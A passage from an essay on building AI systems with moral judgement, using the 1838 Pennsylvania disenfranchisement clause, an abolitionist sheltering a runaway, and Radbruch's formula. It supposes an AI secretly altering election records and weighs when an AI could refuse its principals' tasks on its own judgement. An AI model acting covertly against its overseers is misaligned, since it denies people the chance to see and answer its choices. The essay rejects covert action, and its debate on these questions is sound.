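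If a Black man in Pennsylvania in 1839 had asked such a system whether he could vote, it would have told him truthfully that election officials would refuse his ballot. If he had asked whether the rule was just, it would have said no and given reasons, and it could have helped him write a petition. If asked to draft a similar clause for another state, it could have refused. Its judgment of the rule would have affected its conduct, but only through means that others could see and answer, so it would not have secretly altered election records.

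This would still leave the runaway outside the door. Hannah, the abolitionist whose choice in 1780 was an earlier test, would let him in, so a system that judged slavery correctly needs a reason to do less. One reason is that Hannah acts in one house, while copies of a single system may act in millions at once. An error in the system's judgement would spread before anyone noticed, and people do not yet have reliable ways to check that judgement in advance. But this reason gets weaker as the wrong gets clearer and as people get better at checking. Designers could include an exception like Radbruch's for intolerable laws, under which the system would at least refuse to help the slave-catcher. They would then face the same difficulty he did in deciding when a law becomes intolerable.

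Keeping the standard open raises the question of who may revise it. If the system's owner can rewrite it at will, the assistant's employers could add obedience to the list of virtues. If the standard follows majority opinion, the delegates of 1838 can rewrite it. A better rule would allow revisions only in response to reasons and evidence, give the people affected by a norm a say, and give no weight to how common or old the norm is. Spizzirri warns that a system of oversight can become closed, so people would need to be able to revise these procedures too. The demand to hear everyone affected is a moral commitment, and designers would have to defend it as one.

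Developers could test part of this design by giving a system the surviving arguments about the Pennsylvania clause and asking it to judge the clause. They could then repeat the test with ten copies of every newspaper article in favour. The judgement should stay the same, because the extra copies contain no new reasons. In a third version, they could add testimony from men who had lost the vote about what happened to their neighbourhoods afterwards. The system should take this testimony into account because it is new evidence. If its judgement changed with the number of copies but not with the testimony, it would be measuring how often people repeated a view.
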